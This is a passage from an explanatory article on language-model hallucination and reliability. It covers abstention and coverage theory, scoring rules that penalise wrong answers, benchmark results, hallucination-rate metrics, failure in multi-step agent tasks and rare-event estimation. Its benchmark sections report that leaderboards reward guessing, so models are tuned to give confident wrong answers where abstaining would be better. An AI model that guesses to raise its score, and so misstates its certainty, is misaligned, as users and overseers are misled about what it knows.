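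The model's answers may often have matched the altered evidence, so whether it erred depends on the choice of ground truth, as with the address of Sherlock Holmes. A fact-checker's answers must be true of the real world, and the people who spread misinformation choose what evidence it will find. An airline's passengers have no motive to plant false evidence, but an out-of-date page in the airline's rulebook would mislead its chatbot in much the same way.

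## Avoiding errors by declining to answer or saying less

A model that lacks a fact can avoid an error by replying that it doesn't know. OpenAI bases its claim that hallucinations are not inevitable on this option. Xu and colleagues, whose paper is titled "Hallucination is Inevitable", also grant that a model that never answers makes no errors. They disagree with OpenAI about whether declining to answer counts as an error and how much a model has to answer.

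In the theorems of Xu and colleagues, each input has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" is an error unless it is that output. Their diagonal argument depends on this. If the ground truth accepted "I don't know" for every input, a one-line program that always returned those words would make no errors. OpenAI instead sorts replies into right answers, errors and abstentions, and regards errors as worse than abstentions. By that standard, an airline chatbot that replied "Please ask our staff" to every question would be free of hallucinations, but it would answer none of the questions. To judge a model that may abstain, we therefore also need to know its *coverage*, the set or share of inputs to which it gives a definite answer.

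### Sentences that have a proof or a disproof

Imamura asks how much a system can answer if it never errs. The system is a computable function that replies to every question with "yes", "no" or an abstention. It is *sound* if every "yes" and "no" it gives is correct, and it *covers* a set of questions if it answers "yes" or "no" to all of them. A system that always abstains is therefore sound but covers no questions.

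A set of questions *separates* two sets, A and B, that have no question in common if it contains all of A and none of B. A and B are *computably inseparable* if no program can decide membership of any set that separates them. Suppose the right answer is "yes" to every question in A and "no" to every question in B, and that a sound system covers both sets. The questions it answers with "yes" then separate A from B, and a program can decide whether a question is among them by running the system and checking for a "yes". This is impossible if A and B are computably inseparable, so no sound system can cover both, even if it abstains on every question outside them.

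In arithmetic, for example, A could be the set of sentences that some standard axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication prove, such as "There are infinitely many primes". B could be the set of sentences that the same axioms refute, such as "There is a largest prime". We assume that everything the axioms prove is true. Gödel showed that some sentences are in neither set. The system may abstain on all of those, but it must answer "yes" to every sentence in A and "no" to every sentence in B.

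No program can do this, even though every sentence that needs an answer has a proof or a disproof. Suppose a program P did. With Gödel's methods we can write a sentence G that the axioms prove equivalent to "P does not answer 'yes' to G". If P answers "yes" to G, the axioms can prove this by following P's computation step by step, so they refute G, and P should have answered "no". If P answers "no" or abstains, the axioms can prove that too, so they prove G, and P should have answered "yes".

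A program could go through all possible proofs in order and reply when it finds a proof or disproof of the sentence. It would never be wrong, and it would eventually answer every sentence in A and B. But it would run forever on a sentence in neither set, and Imamura distinguishes this from abstaining. A time limit would make it abstain, but it would also abstain on sentences whose proofs take longer than the limit to find. For some harder pairs of sets, he shows that even allowing a program to run forever doesn't help.

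Every sound system of this kind must abstain on infinitely many sentences that have a proof or a disproof, by the same table argument as for the halting problem. Adding entries to a table can always improve such a system, but no finite table can cover all of these sentences.

Imamura doesn't claim a new theorem of computability theory, since logicians have known about inseparable sets for decades. He describes his result as a worst-case theorem, which gives no error rates and doesn't compare ways of deciding when to abstain. The limit doesn't apply to Presburger arithmetic or to any finite set of prompts, because a program can answer all the questions in either. An airline's chatbot therefore has to abstain only when it hasn't learned or worked out the answer.

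### The price of a wrong answer

Real models are rarely certain, so their developers have to decide how confident a model should be before it answers. A scoring rule can express that decision. Give a right answer 1 point and an abstention 0, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

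$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

The average score for answering is positive only if p, the probability of being right, is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 points and an abstention scores 0. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, while one with a 70 per cent chance scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which is worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also use an equivalent version that gives 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error.

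Suppose the airline's chatbot receives 1,000 questions and its confidence is calibrated. It is 99 per cent confident in its answers to 600 of them, 80 per cent in its answers to 200 and 40 per cent in its answers to the other 200. The table shows the expected results of three policies and their total scores under three penalties for a wrong answer.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | No penalty | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
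|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 834 | 166 | 0 | **834** | 336 | −660 |
| Answer above 75% confidence | 754 | 46 | 200 | 754 | **616** | 340 |
| Answer above 90% confidence | 594 | 6 | 400 | 594 | 576 | **540** |

Each policy is best under one of the penalties. Moving from the first policy to the second prevents 120 errors but loses 80 right answers, and moving from the second to the third prevents 40 more errors but loses another 160 right answers. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a false claim about how much weight an elevator can carry.

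This trade-off is so favourable only because the chatbot is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If it were 83.4 per cent confident on all 1,000 questions, it would still make 166 errors when it answered everything, but a threshold could only let through all of its answers or none. No threshold works in the experiments of Guo and Li, where small models assigned some false strings as much confidence as true ones.

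Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how well ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters distinguish answerable questions from questions nobody could answer with the information given. Before a model produced its first word, they subtracted its strongest tendency to begin an abstention from its strongest tendency to begin an answer. The difference was larger for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one about 81 per cent of the time. But the models leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions (range 11 to 41 per cent).

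Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the activity of the few components that most affected this decision, typically about 5 per cent of the model. The classifier chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own leaning, and it reduced unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. At least some hallucinations therefore happen even though the model contains usable signs that it should abstain. The questions were designed to be unanswerable, for instance because a supporting document was missing, so the results are weaker evidence about answerable questions on which the model is mistaken.

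### Tests that reward guessing

A test that counts only right answers corresponds to t = 0, where guessing with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. OpenAI gives the example of a model that has no information about someone's birthday. Guessing 10 September gives it a 1-in-365 chance of scoring, while answering "I don't know" always scores zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose and tune models by such scores, and so end up with models that guess.

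"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten benchmarks that feature on influential leaderboards and found that only WildBench gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench grades replies on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a model may still score higher by inventing an answer than by saying it doesn't know.

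Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show that a ranking can leave out a lot of information. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on the questions, first alone and then with an added instruction to always make a best guess because errors carried no penalty.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
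| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini gives more right answers than GPT-5-mini, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. (OpenAI's 2025 figures differ by a few points, and by more for how often GPT-5-mini abstained, but show the same pattern.) With the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini gives more right answers than o4-mini, so its lower score on the plain questions came from abstaining more often. Abstaining was justified, because guessing raised GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9.

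Kalai and colleagues propose *open-rubric* tests, in which each question comes with its scoring rule. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams. To see whether such tests would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations, they tried a simple check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. It returned the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check, then with it.

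| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

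The check lowers ordinary accuracy (the first column) for every model, which would discourage a developer from using it. But it also reduces the share of wrong answers (the difference between the first two columns), from about 44 to 14 per cent for GPT-5 and from about 28 to 9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

The check improves every score in the other three columns, but for different reasons. In the second column, the penalty by itself makes the check worthwhile, even though the models don't know the rule. In the third column, errors carry no penalty, so abstaining has no benefit. When its two answers disagreed, the model instead picked the better one. Because this procedure differs from the original check, the column doesn't show that stating the rule makes the original check improve plain accuracy. The clearest benefit of stating the rule is that models adapt to it. With a penalty of 1 and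 no check, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

The four models didn't adapt enough to the stated penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues also admit that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so the plain questions are closer to actual use.

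Comparing two answers also can't catch an error that the model repeats, such as a falsehood it learned from its training data. The chatbot that gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday would have abstained under this check because its answers differed.

### How to read a hallucination rate

Published hallucination rates can be hard to compare because they divide the number of errors by different totals. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Models have no access to tools and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, though the size of the penalty isn't given in the prompt.

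They define the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{abstentions}}.$$

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, counting only the questions it did not get right. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was right on 39 per cent of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. It was therefore wrong on 81 per cent of the remaining 61 per cent, or about 49 per cent of all questions.

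The table compares this measure with two others for four models. The last two columns, and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus, were calculated from the published scores. The last column leaves out partly right answers.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
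| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the four models, but its definite answers were the most likely to be wrong. It abstained often, and when it did answer these questions, it was wrong more often than right. Only three of the 36 models tested had a main score above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth.

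Scores have since improved a lot. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000. On the new set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, so it must be wrong on about 22 per cent of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11 per cent imply that it is right on about 59 per cent of questions and wrong on about 5 per cent. Fable 5.1 is a better choice than Gemini 4 Carbon only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one.

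Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is about 69 per cent because it abstains or gives a partly right answer on only about 10 per cent of the questions. If it got all of those right, its number of errors would stay the same, but its hallucination rate would rise to 100 per cent. Both accuracy and hallucination rate affect the company's overall ranking of models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test counts for 10 per cent of the overall index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5 per cent. The extra right answers would raise Fable 5.1's net score on the test from 46 to 56, but lower the points it gets from these two parts of the index from about 8.4 to 7.8.

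A very weak model can have a low hallucination rate. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking of September 2026, which used the earlier questions, was 1 per cent. It belonged to the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B, which presumably abstained on nearly every question. OpenAI similarly argues that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline to answer questions in the language, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

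*KGHaluBench* (2026) reports its rates as shares of all questions, including those a model declined to answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described the subject correctly for 38.8 per cent of questions. But Llama hallucinated on 30.0 per cent and Gemma on 58.7 per cent, because Llama abstained on most of the rest and Gemma hardly ever abstained. In this comparison, Llama's caution didn't reduce its share of correct descriptions. Other models in the test may have been too cautious. GPT-5-Mini, for example, declined to answer about half of the questions.

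### Abstentions that contain errors

An abstention can still contain falsehoods, because models often say more than "I don't know". *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist, so declining to answer is the right response. A manual check of 64 such abstentions found that 23 also contained specific claims about related concepts, and in 11 of the 64 those claims included something false or invented. A grader that checked only for an admission of ignorance would have passed all 64.

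In longer work, a model can leave out a doubtful claim and still deliver the rest. Whether this helps also depends on the scoring. In a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Under that rule, including a doubtful detail risks the credit for the whole document, so leaving it out is often better.

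### Valid text and the full range of text

A model that writes freely can avoid errors by choosing what to write. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves that such a model can eventually stop making errors, even if it never sees an example of one.

In this setting, a *language* is an infinite set of valid strings. An adversary secretly picks one language, K, from a numbered list of candidates. The adversary then shows the model strings from K one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each example, the model has to produce a string that it hasn't been shown. The model succeeds if, from some point on, all of its strings belong to K.

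Valid examples can't rule out a candidate that is too large. If K is the multiples of 4, every example is also an even number, so the examples never rule out the candidate "all even numbers". A model that used this candidate might wrongly produce 6. Kleinberg and Mullainathan solve this by favouring small candidates. After t examples, the model takes the first t candidates and discards any that don't contain every example. From the rest, it picks the last one that lies entirely inside every remaining candidate before it on the list, and produces a new string from it.

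To see why this works, consider the candidates that come before K on the list. There are finitely many, and each one either contains all of K or lacks some string in K. The adversary eventually shows a missing string for each candidate of the second type, and the model discards it. From then on, K lies inside every remaining candidate before it, so K meets the condition. Any later candidate that meets the condition must lie inside K. The model therefore picks either K or a part of K, and all of its strings are valid. (No program can always check whether one infinite set lies inside another, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan also give a version that only needs to test whether particular strings belong to particular candidates.)

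A model that avoids errors this way may produce only a small part of K. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) show that for many lists of candidates, a model can't also have *breadth*, meaning that it can produce every unseen string in K and nothing outside K.

For example, let candidate n consist of all the even numbers and the first n odd numbers, and add one more candidate that contains all whole numbers. A model that produces only even numbers is always valid, but it never produces an odd number. Suppose another model has breadth for every candidate. The adversary can show numbers from candidate 1 until the model's range matches that candidate, which must happen eventually because candidate 1 might be K. The adversary then does the same with candidate 2, which adds one odd number, and so on forever. Over time, the adversary shows every whole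 number, so K is the candidate that contains them all. But the model's range has been too small infinitely often, so it doesn't have breadth for K after all. A model whose range always included every whole number would avoid this problem, but it would make errors whenever K was one of the smaller candidates.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas prove that this conflict arises for a broad class of models, including those that predict one token at a time, whenever valid examples alone are not enough to identify K. The conflict disappears if the model also receives invalid strings labelled as invalid. In the example, labelling 7 as invalid rules out every candidate that contains 7, including the one with all whole numbers. The model can then identify K by searching down the list, as Gold's learner does. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after pretraining could provide such labels for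 real models by marking which of their outputs are wrong.

When the list of candidates is infinite, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's guarantee generally doesn't specify how many examples it takes before the errors stop. A chatbot also has less freedom than their model to keep to safe topics, since a true sentence about guitars doesn't help a passenger who asks about a cello.

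## From a low error rate to a reliable deployment

Suppose the imaginary airline's chatbot errs on one message in a thousand. That rate may be low enough for single questions about baggage but too high for a long task in which every step has to be right, or for questions where one wrong reply does serious harm. The airline also has to verify that the rate is that low, which is harder for lower rates.

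### Tasks with many steps

After a storm, the airline uses an *agent*, a language model that takes actions as well as writing replies, to rebook its passengers. Suppose that the task has n steps, that all of them must succeed, and that each step fails with probability e, independently of the others. The probability that every step succeeds is $(1-e)^n$, so

$$\Pr(\text{task fails}) = 1-(1-e)^n.$$

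| Steps | e = 1% | e = 0.1% | e = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.0% |

An agent that averages one error per 1,000 steps will fail a 1,000-step task 63 per cent of the time. To finish the task 99 per cent of the time, it needs an error rate of about one in 100,000 steps.

The figure of 63 per cent depends heavily on steps failing independently. If we know only that each of the 1,000 steps fails with a probability of 0.001, the task's failure rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 100 per cent. It would be 0.1 per cent if errors shared a cause, so that one task in a thousand went wrong at every step and the rest had no errors, and 100 per cent if every task contained exactly one error. The average is one failed step per task in each case.

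An average over steps can also hide one very unreliable step. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general formula for the probability of at least one bad output from n queries with different probabilities $p_i$:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If steps fail independently, and step $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, then for a given average error rate the probability that at least one step fails is smallest when all the $p_i$ are equal. If 999 steps never fail and one always does, the average error rate is still 0.001, but a task that needs every step never succeeds.

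### Checking and repeating steps

Few real tasks are as unforgiving as the formula. An agent can check that a passenger's new flight exists before it cancels the old one, and try again if it doesn't. Suppose that a check catches a share c of the errors and never rejects a correct step, and that the agent repeats a step until it passes. If each attempt is independent, the probability that the accepted step is wrong is

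$$\frac{e(1-c)}{1-ec} \ \approx\ e(1-c).$$

With e = 0.001 and a check that catches 99 per cent of errors, the 1,000-step task fails 1 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent without the check. If the check catches 90 per cent of errors, the task fails 9.5 per cent of the time, and if it catches half, 39 per cent. A mediocre check therefore still leaves a high failure rate, and a second language model may be no better than that if it shares the first one's misconceptions.

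The calculation also assumes that the chance of success on a second attempt doesn't depend on whether the first failed. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested how often this holds for simple arithmetic in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026). They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. They gave each version to three fairly small models several times and took the majority answer.

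Most of the remaining errors came from very few inputs. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82 per cent of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one such case, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In another problem, 86 per cent of a Qwen model's failures occurred when a recipe ratio had exactly one part water, and the model unnecessarily converted cups to teaspoons. Majority voting removed random errors but did not correct these.

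If an agent gets a step wrong on every attempt, a good check can still stop it from continuing with the wrong result. The agent is then stuck, and the best it can do is hand the case to a member of staff. Some errors can also be reversed. For example, the airline can move a passenger it has put on the wrong flight if someone notices before departure. The important number in practice is therefore the probability of an error that nobody catches in time.

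### Half the time or four times in five

The length of task an agent can manage depends strongly on how often it has to succeed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with *time horizons*. It gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a human expert. It fits a curve for the probability of success against task length. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way.

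METR put the 50 per cent horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The 80 per cent horizon was three hours and six minutes, according to a second-hand source, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 per cent therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of at least five. The exact factor is unknown because METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

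An airline would want reliability above 80 per cent. Purely as an illustration, if we assume a 50 per cent horizon of exactly 16 hours and extend the same type of curve (logistic in the logarithm of task length), the 99 per cent horizon would be about four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But it expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace to those it measures.

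METR's results also show that failures cluster by task. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3 per cent of tasks, rather than the two thirds observed. Letting an agent try again may therefore help little on the tasks it fails, but a company can learn which tasks the agent handles reliably and use it only for those.

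### What an error costs

Error mass counts all errors equally. To take harm into account, let c(s) be the cost of the model's reply to input s, with a cost of zero if the reply is acceptable. The expected loss per message is

$$L = \sum_s \mu(s)\,c(s).$$

If every error costs the same amount, L is that amount times the error mass.

Suppose the airline uses the same chatbot to describe in-flight films and to tell passengers which travel documents they need, and that it errs once in a thousand replies in both uses. A million replies in each use would contain about 1,000 errors. The film errors would cost about $100 in total if each one costs 10 cents in goodwill, while the travel document errors would cost about $800,000 if each one is a wrong answer about a visa that costs $800 for a missed flight.

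Costs can differ just as much within one use. The earlier chatbot was wrong about seat changes, which made up 9.9 per cent of messages, and cellos, which made up 0.1 per cent. If a wrong answer about seats costs $1 of staff time and one about a cello costs $1,000 for an extra seat at the last minute, seats contribute about 10 cents to the expected loss per message and cellos contribute $1. The cello question accounts for only 1 per cent of the errors but 91 per cent of the loss. A developer would therefore fix the seat question first to reduce the error mass, but the cello question first to reduce the loss.

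Expected loss can be too simple a measure when the worst outcome is ruinous. A certain loss of $1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected value, but the airline could easily absorb the first and might not survive the second. Engineers can tolerate rare failures in data compression partly because the sender can transmit a message again, but nobody can restore a booking database after an agent deletes the only copy. When people choose inputs to cause failures, the average error rate on ordinary messages is almost useless for predicting how often they will succeed.

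### How many tests a low error rate requires

Suppose the airline tests its chatbot on N messages and finds no errors. The true error rate p may still be above zero, since a clean run has a probability of $(1-p)^N$. We can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p that would make a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \ \approx\ \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \ \approx\ \frac{3}{N}.$$

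This is the *rule of three*. A thousand tests without an error show that the rate is at most about 0.3 per cent. Showing that the rate is at most one in a million takes about three million tests without an error. If one test fails, the airline needs about 4.7 million in total.

Kim and colleagues found no failures in a million samples for some pairs of model and problem. They give an upper limit of 5.3 failures per million for these pairs, which is higher than the rule of three would give because they use a 99 per cent interval. Estimating a failure rate takes more samples than setting an upper limit on it. They calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million runs.

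A computer can run three million tests, but the replies also need grading. At one minute each, that would take one person 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. An automatic grader is faster but makes mistakes. If it misses a fifth of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/N to 3.75/N. If it also rejects one correct reply in a thousand, the airline has about 3,000 false alarms to review.

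The rule assumes the test messages are an independent random sample of those in actual use, so it does not cover changes in what passengers ask about, such as the one the storm caused. It also assumes the chatbot stays the same. An airline that receives 10,000 messages a day would need 300 days to collect three million, and its baggage rules or the model behind the chatbot could easily change in that time.

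### Very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss requirements such as fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour for a system on a civil aircraft. They calculate that even at exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure of that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many other critical systems.

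If failures occur at a constant rate, the rule of three applies to hours as well as to messages. Showing that the rate is at most $10^{-9}$ per hour would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still last about 342 years.

Finding and fixing faults can make a system more reliable, but the testing required may grow faster than the reliability. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures in a command and control system whose developers fixed the software after each failure. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken about 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimated average had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long.

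They explain this by differences in how often faults cause failures. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early. Once developers have fixed them, the remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. No statistical model can overcome this, because the test contains too little information about such rare events.

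A fix can also introduce a new fault. To be sure it hasn't, one has to run the new version for a long time as well. This is a particular concern with language models, because training a model to answer one question correctly can change its answers to others. If the airline finds an error on the last of three million tests and retrains the chatbot, it can't simply count the earlier successes as evidence about the new version.

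Software is also harder to test than other engineered systems because success in one case doesn't guarantee success in similar or easier ones. A bridge that holds 50 tonnes will normally hold 40, so one test covers many lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini point out that digital systems aren't continuous in this way, since failures come from particular combinations of events. In the juggling problem, for example, a model that can work out most fractions of 84 may still get 2/7 wrong.

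They conclude that, with the methods then available, nobody could demonstrate ultra-high reliability in a system that relied on complex software. Combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, would raise the level one could demonstrate, but not by enough. Ricky Butler and George Finelli reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also consider running several separately written programs and comparing their results. If three programs each failed independently once in a thousand hours, they would rarely fail together. But demonstrating independence at very low failure rates would again take an impossible amount of testing. The same objection applies to an airline that has three language models vote on each reply, since the models may have learned the same false statement from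 the same web pages.

A system could be that reliable, but testing alone can't show it. Some uses need less reliability. If a chatbot has to be right 99.9 per cent of the time, ordinary testing can easily check whether it is.

### Testing the inputs most likely to fail

Testers can often make do with fewer runs if they concentrate on inputs that are likely to cause errors and then correct for having done so. This is called *importance sampling*. If inputs occur with distribution μ in use and the testers draw them from another distribution ν, then

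$$\text{error mass} = \mathbb{E}_{S\sim\nu}\!\left[\frac{\mu(S)}{\nu(S)}\,\mathbf{1}\{h(S)\notin F(S)\}\right].$$

The last factor is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the fraction gives less weight to inputs that the testers included too often.

Suppose 0.1 per cent of messages are about cellos, and the chatbot gets 20 per cent of these wrong and makes no other errors. A random test of 1,000 messages would contain about one cello question and probably no errors. If the testers make half of the 1,000 messages about cellos, they will find about 100 errors. Each error gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated error rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.02 per cent, which matches the true rate.

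The method depends on the testers knowing which kinds of questions cause errors. If the chatbot also fails on questions about bicycles and the testers hardly ever include one, they will usually miss these errors and estimate too low a rate. Occasionally they will find one, give it a very large weight, and estimate too high a rate.

Kim and colleagues used a program to find the difficult inputs. It starts with a uniform sample, checks which names and numbers occur in the failures, makes those more common in the next sample, and repeats this ten times. In the best case, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision. Most of the gains were much smaller, though usually more than twofold. There was almost no gain on a problem where the same model failed 2.59 per cent of the time and the failures were more spread out. The method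 also needs a list of variables and a correct answer for every version of the problem, which a maths template supplies but passengers' messages do not.

### Estimating events too rare to observe

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating much smaller probabilities. They used three tiny transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish tokens. Each method estimated how often a model would assign the highest probability to a particular next token. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on $2^{32}$ inputs (about 4.3 billion), but gave each method only $2^{16}$ runs (65,536).

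Two of their methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that make the target token more likely. The other two don't need to find such an input. One of these records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. From 65,536 real activations it gets about 4.3 billion artificial ones and counts how many would produce the target token.

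Importance sampling did best, and every method beat random sampling, one of them only barely. But searching for inputs can't always work. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that hash by treating the outputs as random.

The ranking of the methods also depends on how one scores them. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero and the score they used is undefined there. Parulekar and Liu object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison on the same models without the adjustment, using a score that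 allows estimates of zero. The importance sampling methods often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens, so they returned zero.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, the probability of passing six thresholds is $(1/10)^6$, or one in a million. At each stage, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the others, and varies the copies slightly. This method was the most accurate, or nearly so, when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. An airline worried about a catastrophe might prefer the recombination method, whereas one that had to investigate every alarm might prefer Parulekar and Liu's.

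Both studies concern single tokens produced by very small models from artificial inputs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) later studied longer outputs in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling of the model's words produces a given event. To do this, they adjust a copy of the model until the event is common, sample from the copy, and weight each output by the original's probability of producing it divided by the copy's. Outputs that are more likely under the copy than under the original therefore count for less.

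It is hard to make every route to the event more likely by a similar factor. If the copy learns only the easiest route, the estimate will leave out the others. Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one type of event, with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the computation needed to adjust the copy. The estimates were still rough. For GPT-2 Small, 95 per cent of repeated estimates of events below $10^{-7}$ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

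In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues proposed a method that needs no adjusted copy of the model. It samples from the original model, periodically checks which unfinished outputs seem closest to the rare event, and devotes more of the remaining runs to those. They report that it is more efficient and reliable than random sampling on safety-related tasks, including with modern large models.

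Most of these methods need access to a model's internal workings, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't use them without its supplier's help. They also need a precise test for the event. It is easy to check whether an output contains a certain token, but harder to check whether it contains a false statement about airline policy. Wu and Hilton suggest using another language model's verdict to define events such as "the code has a bug". The estimate is then the probability that the second model reports a bug. If that model wrongly reports bugs in one correct output in a thousand, the method can't establish an error rate of one in a billion, however good the sampling.

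### Forecasting from a small test

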